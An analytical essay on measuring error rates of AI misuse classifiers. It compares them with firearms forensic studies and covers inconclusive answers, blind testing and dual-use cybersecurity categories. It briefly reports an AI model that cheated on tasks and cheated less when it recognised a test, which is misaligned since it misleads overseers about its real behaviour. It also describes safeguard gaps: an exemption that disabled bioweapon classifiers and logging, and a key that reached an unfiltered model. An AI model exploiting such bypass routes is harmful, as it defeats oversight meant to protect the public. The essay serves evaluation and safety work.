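When the answer check missed a biology conversation, the prompt check missed it too about half the time. If the checks failed independently, that figure would be 12%, and overall recall would be about 98.7% instead of 94.8%. An analyst of real traffic, who sees only the flags, would estimate the biology miss rate at about a tenth of its true value and the cybersecurity miss rate at less than 1/200 of its true value.

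OpenAI doesn't confirm either assumption. The figures are consistent with them, since overall recall is no lower than that of the better check and no higher than the two added together. But if OpenAI tested one check on harmful prompts and the other on a separate set of harmful answers, multiplying their miss rates would be meaningless. OpenAI never claimed the 98.7% figure, but it is a useful comparison if the assumptions hold.

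Two checks can tend to miss the same examples even if they have nothing in common, because some examples are hard for both. Suppose neither check misses any of the easy half of the examples, and each misses 20% of the hard half, or 10% overall. If their misses on the hard half are independent, both checks will miss the same 4% of that half. That is 2% of the total, twice the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. A developer could estimate the overlap better by comparing its classifier with a very different source, such as cases that the police discovered, though there may be too few of them to give a precise answer.

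### How well test sets represent real requests

A miss rate from a test set applies to real traffic only if the test requests resemble real harmful ones. The three sources in OpenAI's set probably bias the result in different directions. Borderline cases are harder than most, which makes recall look worse than it is in traffic. The investigators' conversations include only the kinds of attack that somebody has already noticed, which makes recall look better. Synthetic examples can add some of the missing kinds, but only those that their writers thought of.

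The mix of sources in the test set can change the measured recall considerably. Suppose a classifier catches 75% of the borderline cases, 95% of the investigators' conversations and 99% of the synthetic examples. Its recall is 89.7% on an equal mix, but 96.2% if four-fifths of the set is synthetic and the rest is split evenly. If a developer published recall for each source, readers could at least see which kind of request the classifier misses most often. OpenAI says the error rates from its difficult tests of the model's own answers don't represent average traffic, and the same caution applies to its classifier recall.

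Firearms studies have a similar weakness. For example, Cuellar and colleagues found that none of the 28 studies reported using damaged or corroded guns, though criminals presumably use some. None of the researchers had worked out in advance how many guns and examiners they needed. In the later FBI and Ames study, more than 30% of the data were missing because examiners dropped out or didn't answer.

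Inconclusive answers add more uncertainty. Cuellar and colleagues recommend calculating each error rate twice, counting every inconclusive answer first as an identification and then as an elimination. For cartridge cases in the FBI and Ames study, this gives a false negative rate between 1.76% and 25.6%. Both assumptions are extreme, but they show roughly how much the usual figure depends on not counting inconclusive answers as errors. A related problem arises for classifiers when experts disagree about whether a request is harmful.

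A common complaint is that people who volunteer for a study may be better than average. The FBI researchers, Monson and colleagues, had already replied that there is no empirical basis for assuming so. This defense is weak, because without a random sample there is no good basis for assuming that volunteers are typical either, and Cuellar and colleagues cite an analysis that found they weren't.

Cuellar and colleagues are right that error rates in casework remain unknown, but the studies still show that participants did much better than chance on the material they saw. OpenAI's test set is useful in the same limited way. It can show that a classifier catches most of the attacks its developer knows about, and it can reveal a decline from one version to the next.

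### Blind tests in Houston

Cuellar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases into ordinary casework without telling the examiners. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this with firearms since December 2015, as Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) describe in *Blind testing in firearms*. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, fires staff members' guns or guns that the police plan to destroy, and packages the bullets and cartridge cases like police evidence. Staff often mark items with ultraviolet ink, which examiners can't see, to check later which gun fired each one. Since mid-2018, the target has been about one test case a month, or 5% of the usual output.

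*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the center set up its blind testing program without a substantial increase in its budget, but that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find it harder.

In 51 test cases over five and a half years, Houston's examiners made no false eliminations in 386 same-gun comparisons and no false identifications in 143 different-gun comparisons. By the 3/n rule, the false negative rate is below 0.8% and the false positive rate below 2.1%. But the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 119 of the same-gun comparisons and 106 of the different-gun comparisons, and leaving those out raises the limits to 1.1% and about 8%. Comparisons within a case also aren't independent. If each case counts as one test, up to about 6% of cases could contain an error despite the perfect record. A second examiner verified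 every comparison, so the results describe pairs of examiners rather than individuals.

In 2025, Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues used the Houston data to study whether examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. Some examiners had recognized the test cases, one because the gun smelled too old for the supposed case. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), examiners who realized that a case was a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which most researchers don't count as an error. Examiners in studies always know they are being tested. If this makes them answer "inconclusive" more often, the published rates could understate both false positives and false negatives in casework.

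The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The laboratory had only 11 examiners, and three of them spotted the tests. The cases they spotted weren't a random sample, and an item odd enough to be recognized as a test may also be harder to judge. Other researchers dispute the findings, and the journal had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper when Undark reported on it in March 2026. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wrote that the Houston data refute black-box studies as researchers have run them so far, but data from 11 examiners can't support such a broad claim.

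Comparing casework with studies doesn't settle the matter. Examiners in a survey listed by NIST put their inconclusive rate in casework at 20%, while the rate in some studies has exceeded 50%. But the rate was also high, at 40.3%, in tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where examiners usually didn't know they were being tested. Neuman and colleagues say the center deliberately made its test cases difficult, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

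### Test requests in live traffic

A simple classifier can't recognize that it is being tested, but its developers know what is in the test set and can tune the classifier to it. A safety reasoner is a language model, and some language models behave differently when they recognize a test. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic experiment with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat on tasks. It cheated much less when the setup presented the task as a test for cheating. This is a reason to check whether misuse monitors also behave differently when tested, though it doesn't show that they do.

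A developer could copy Houston's method. A separate team would send requests it knows are harmful through ordinary accounts, without telling the people who run the classifiers, and count how many got an answer. The team would need to keep the dangerous answers secure and have replacement accounts ready in case some are banned.

The hard part would be making the requests look real. Houston's quality staff are still working out how to make test bullets look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall. The method also wouldn't measure how many attackers there are, and its miss rate would apply only to the kinds of request the team chose to send. The method's main advantage over an ordinary test set is that the requests go through the whole system, including account checks and any exemptions that turn the classifier off.

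### Requests that never reach the classifier

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that one such exemption kept Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers from running on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The exemption, a setting meant for internal use, switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

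Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

No classifier error rate would reveal this gap, because a classifier's miss rate covers only the requests it reads. If s is the share of harmful requests that bypass the classifier, the miss rate for the classifier and its coverage together is:

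s + (1 − s) × classifier miss rate

If a classifier misses 5.2% of the harmful requests it screens, the combined miss rate is 6.1% when 1% of harmful requests bypass the classifier and 52.6% when half do. These are shares of harmful requests, not of all traffic, so an unfiltered route with very little traffic could still carry most of the harmful requests if attackers learn about it. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, Mowshowitz would see a good chance that they had bypassed them instead of finding a jailbreak.

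Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

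The review is reassuring, but staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so their conclusion depends on how many harmful ones it missed. If Anthropic has a separate record of the red-teaming exercises, it could estimate the miss rate by counting how many of the harmful conversations in that record Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. The Next Web describes another gap on the same platforms. A few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

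Looking for such gaps would take only a few test requests. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes thousands of tests, but five give a 97% chance of detecting a filter that misses half of what it should block, and one can expose a route with no filter at all. To find the gap on the feedback platforms, the team would have had to use a real contractor account and check whether the classifier had run, because a refusal could have come from the model itself.

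## How borderline cases change both rates

After a classifier rules on a test request, someone has to decide whether the verdict was a mistake. Blocking a grade-school algebra problem is clearly a mistake, but blocking a request to scan a company's public servers may not be, because both security staff and criminals do that. Firearms researchers have a similar difficulty with inconclusive answers, and how they count these answers can change an error rate more than thirtyfold.

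### Three error rates from one set of answers

In the 2014 Ames Laboratory study of cartridge cases, examiners gave these answers:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |

Nobody disputes the counts, but they give three different false positive rates.

| How inconclusive answers count | False positive rate | False negative rate |
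|---|---|---|
| As correct | 1.0% (22 of 2,178) | 0.37% (4 of 1,090) |
| Left out | 1.5% (22 of 1,443) | 0.37% (4 of 1,079) |
| As errors | 34.8% (757 of 2,178) | 1.4% (15 of 1,090) |

PCAST used a false positive rate of 1.5% and gave the 1.0% rate in a footnote, as 1 in 99. The false positive rate varies so much because examiners were undecided on a third of the different-gun pairs but only 1% of the same-gun pairs.

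In a 2005 FBI study that PCAST also reviewed, examiners made no false identifications in 704 comparisons of cartridge cases and bullets from different guns, but they answered "inconclusive" in 97% of them and gave only 18 firm answers. Even if the comparisons had been independent, no errors in 18 firm answers would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as about 15%. Counting all 704 as correct would lower that limit to 0.4%.

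Leaving out inconclusive answers can also produce absurd error rates. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) reanalyzed the bullet comparisons from the later FBI and Ames study. Among examiners who never eliminated a gun based on its individual marks, the false positive rate for bullets from different guns was 0.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct. It was 100% if those answers are left out, because the only firm answers these examiners gave on those pairs were false identifications.

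### Whether an undecided examiner has made a mistake

If every inconclusive answer counts as correct, an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that "inconclusive" should count as correct only when the items don't contain enough information for a firm answer. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the consensus of a study's participants, should determine which items those are.

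Examiners reply that some evidence is too poor to judge. The Texas Forensic Science Commission agrees, noting that an examiner who forces a firm answer from a badly marked bullet could violate the state's professional code. Examiners also told the commission that they hesitate to eliminate a gun whose class characteristics match, because an elimination means that the gun could never have fired the bullet, and a gun's fine marks can change with time and conditions. According to Luby and Kadane, the FBI doesn't let its examiners eliminate based on individual marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model.

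Poor evidence can justify an inconclusive answer in a particular case, but it can't explain the Ames results. The same 25 pistols produced both the same-gun and the different-gun pairs, so the marks were about equally clear in both. Examiners were still 33 times as likely to be undecided about a different-gun pair as about a same-gun pair. Laboratory rules and examiners' reluctance to eliminate a gun are better explanations, and neither depends on the quality of the evidence.

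If the majority sets the answer key, as in Dror and Scurich's consensus test, many correct eliminations could count as mistakes. In the later FBI and Ames study, a second examiner judged many of the same bullets. When the bullets came from different guns and the first examiner had correctly eliminated the gun, the second answered "inconclusive" 61% of the time.

Luby and Kadane ask whether indecision comes from the examiners or the items, rather than grading each answer. Suppose eight examiners judge four items and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. The examiners are responsible if two of them were undecided about every item and the other six about none, whereas the item is responsible if all eight were undecided about the same one. For real data, Luby and Kadane measure how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and between items, and treat the examiners' share of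 that variation as the share of inconclusive answers that might be errors. If that share were half in the Ames study, the false positive rate would be 17.9%.

The method is a sensible way to compare studies, but it can't detect a bad habit that all examiners share. If every examiner refused to eliminate based on individual marks, they would agree perfectly, and the method would attribute the missing eliminations to the items rather than to the examiners.

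In work summarized by CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, the statisticians Heike Hofmann, Susan VanderPlas and Alicia Carriquiry propose calculating two error rates. The rate for the whole process would count inconclusive answers as errors, but the rate for examiners would not. For different-gun pairs in the Ames study, the examiner rate is 1.0% and the process rate is 34.8%. A laboratory manager checking staff for false matches needs the examiner rate. Both rates matter to an innocent suspect, because an inconclusive answer also leaves him under suspicion.

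Hofmann and her colleagues also found that many studies can't provide either rate for different-gun pairs. When a test kit contains bullets from several known guns, an examiner who finds a match may stop there, so nobody knows how many of the other guns the examiner ruled out. Researchers can still calculate how often examiners fail to recognize a true match. Hofmann and her colleagues think this favors the prosecution, since the missing figure is the one a defendant would use to challenge a match.

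Closed-pool designs also affect how often examiners reach a conclusion. In four closed-pool studies, only 23 of 10,230 answers (0.2%) were inconclusive, compared with 34% of answers for different-gun pairs in the Ames study.

### What a pair of error rates leaves out

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), the NIST researchers whose approach Texas adopted, think it is a mistake to search for the right formula. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, they argue that an inconclusive answer makes no claim about the source, so it can't be correct or incorrect. They use two hypothetical methods to show why a full table of answers is better than two error rates.

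| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method A, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method B, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method B, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods A and B both have a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 1%. But method A is four times as likely to give an inconclusive answer when the sources differ as when they are the same, and for method B the reverse is true. A juror who knew only the error rates couldn't tell whether an inconclusive answer helped or hurt the defendant.

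Real studies also differ in which comparisons leave examiners undecided. In Luby and Kadane's figures, which count unusable items as inconclusive, examiners were about three times as likely to be undecided about bullets from different guns as about bullets from the same gun. Fingerprint examiners were 2.2 times as likely to be undecided when the prints came from the same finger. This difference counts against another proposal by Hofmann and her colleagues, to treat inconclusive answers as eliminations. The rule fits the Ames results well, but for fingerprints it would turn weak evidence of a match into evidence against one.

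The 2023 proficiency test with the 19% false positive rate shows how much information a full table can add. For the three bullets from a different gun of the same brand, the Texas commission compared the results of all participants with those of the 18 from Texas.

| | False identification | Inconclusive | Correct elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Texas participants | 0% | 67% | 33% |

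The Texas examiners had a far lower false positive rate than the other examiners, but they correctly eliminated the gun about as often. They were undecided where others made false identifications. This caution protects defendants from a false match, but it doesn't show that the Texas examiners are better at recognizing a different gun. There were also only 18 of them, so the difference may not hold up in a larger group.

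In *‘Inconclusives’*, a commentary on Luby and Kadane's paper, Biedermann (2026) sees common ground between them and Swofford and colleagues, because both look at the parts of a study before summarizing it. The full table is still the better starting point, partly because it shows why it is wrong to call 34.8% a false positive rate. Examiners failed to eliminate the gun in 34.8% of different-gun pairs, but they declared a false match in only 1.0%.

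### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

A misuse classifier can't return "inconclusive", but the people who write its rules still have to deal with requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power system, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
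| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

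Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. It blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and could do great harm. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, do high-risk tasks every day.

Low-risk dual-use requests most resemble inconclusive answers. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very concerning, but blocks many of them as part of its safety margin. It defines false positives as blocks of "genuinely benign prompts", so a blocked request to scan a public server is not clearly a false positive or a correct block.

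### The same blocks, different error rates

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 invented requests from these categories.

| Category | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 200 | 196 | 4 |
| High-risk dual use | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Low-risk dual use | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Benign | 400 | 8 | 392 |

The developer has to decide what to do with the 200 low-risk requests before calculating either rate.

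| How the low-risk requests count | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but blocking them is not an error | 1.3% (8 of 600) | 6.0% (24 of 400) |
| Left out | 2.0% (8 of 400) | 6.0% (24 of 400) |
| Harmless, and blocking them is an error | 21.3% (128 of 600) | 6.0% (24 of 400) |
| Harmful | 2.0% (8 of 400) | 17.3% (104 of 600) |

The classifier made the same 504 blocks in every row. A developer who wanted a low false positive rate could choose the first row, a critic could choose the third, and both would be reporting the verdicts accurately. The last row raises the miss rate, because the 80 low-risk requests that got through now count as misses.

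An error rate can also change over time even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic classes a request to find a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if they can. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests in an old test set move from high-risk to low-risk, so a block that was correct in March could be a false positive by June. A test set should therefore include the date of its labels as well as the date of the model.

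### Breaking the rules and doing harm

All four rows measure the classifier against a written policy. They don't measure whether a block prevented any harm, which a user cares about more. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", so a policy based only on the request treats the two alike.

Suppose that only ten of the 200 high-risk requests come from attackers and the other 190 come from defenders. The classifier can't distinguish between the two groups and blocks 90% of each, which is nine requests from attackers and 171 from defenders. All 180 blocks are correct under the policy, but 171 of them are false positives if only requests from attackers count as harmful.

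Suppose also that everyone who made a prohibited request was an attacker and nobody who made a low-risk or benign one was. Across the whole test, the false positive rate is then 37.8% (299 of 790) and the miss rate is 2.4% (5 of 210). The classifier looks much worse for legitimate users and better at stopping attackers than it does under the policy rates.

Swofford and colleagues draw a similar distinction in forensic science. They call an answer appropriate if the examiner followed the method's rules, and correct if it matches the true source. An examiner can follow every rule and still be wrong. In a firearms study, the researchers fire the guns themselves, so they know the true source of each bullet. Someone writing test requests for a misuse classifier can know which category each belongs to, but an invented request has no real user whose intentions could determine whether answering it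 would do harm.

Policy error is therefore much easier to measure, and it is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to retrain a classifier. But it doesn't measure whether the policy is good. A classifier that perfectly enforced a rule against all penetration testing would have no policy errors and would block every penetration tester. Interpreting the text more accurately wouldn't help them either, because the missing information is about the person making the request. For high-risk requests, identity checks and access programs can reduce harm errors that retraining can't.

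### How far experts disagree

Two people may apply the same written policy differently. The firearms data show how much trained experts can differ on borderline material. The Texas commission compiled the later FBI and Ames study's results for bullets that two examiners judged.

| First examiner | Second: identification | Second: inconclusive | Second: elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 601 | 109 | 13 |
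| Inconclusive | 93 | 841 | 379 |
| Elimination | 14 | 451 | 277 |

The examiners agreed on 1,719 of 2,778 comparisons, or 62%. If they had answered at random but used each answer just as often, they would have agreed on about 37%. One examiner declared a match and the other an elimination in only 27 comparisons. In 97% of the disagreements, one examiner gave a firm answer and the other didn't.

People who label requests to an AI model may agree with each other more often than firearms examiners do, because they can consult lists like Anthropic's, or less often, because they have to guess at a user's purpose. The firearms figures don't show which is true, but they suggest that most disagreements would be between neighboring categories, such as high-risk and low-risk dual use. Those labels also changed the rates most in the invented test.

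Labeling mistakes limit how good a classifier can look. Suppose a test set contains 500 requests labeled harmless, but the policy actually prohibits 25 of them. A classifier that applied the policy perfectly would flag all 25 and get a false positive rate of 5%. The two disputed misses in OpenAI's GPT-5 jailbreak test were a small example of this problem.

A developer could avoid the problem by keeping only the requests on which all its experts agree, much like leaving out inconclusive answers in a forensic study. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because requests that divide experts are probably difficult for a classifier too. BioTIER's three rounds of expert review may have had some of this effect. A developer who drops disputed requests should at least report how many there were and how often the classifier blocked them.

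### Rules, categories and fallbacks

Publishing the labeling rules is the easiest remedy. Anthropic's lists let a penetration tester see that Fable 5 will block most of the job by design, and let a critic argue that a particular task belongs in another category. But the rules alone don't show how well the classifier follows them, and "a large fraction" of low-risk requests could mean 30% or 80%.

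A table of outcomes by category would let readers decide for themselves how to count the low-risk requests. It is the closest equivalent to the table that Swofford and colleagues want from forensic laboratories. NIST reports one practitioner's view that the forensic version will be hard to put into practice at first, partly because many laboratories would need to collect new data. A developer with a labeled test set already has the data and only needs to count the outcomes in each category.

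The drawback is that each category contains fewer requests than the whole test. Four misses in 200 prohibited requests is a miss rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Four broad categories are still practical, but forty would need a far larger test set.

For a product like Fable 5, the table also needs a separate column for fallbacks. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an inconclusive option gives an examiner two thresholds, and the examiner makes no decision on cases that fall between them. A fallback is a similar middle outcome. The next table splits the 504 blocks from the invented test into fallbacks and refusals.

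| Category | Stronger model answers | Weaker model answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 4 | 16 | 180 |
| High-risk dual use | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| Low-risk dual use | 80 | 115 | 5 |
| Benign | 392 | 8 | 0 |

If only a refusal counts as a false positive, the false positive rate for low-risk and benign requests together falls from 21.3% to 0.8%. But the developer can't count a fallback to the weaker model as an answer for harmless users and as a block for attackers without checking what that model wrote. The false negative rate would stay at 6% if the weaker model's answers to prohibited and high-risk requests added nothing to what an attacker could find elsewhere, but it would rise to 40% if they were as useful as the stronger model's.

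The fallback column therefore raises a question that the other two remedies don't. To answer it, the developer would have to grade the weaker model's answers to the 136 prohibited and high-risk requests it received.
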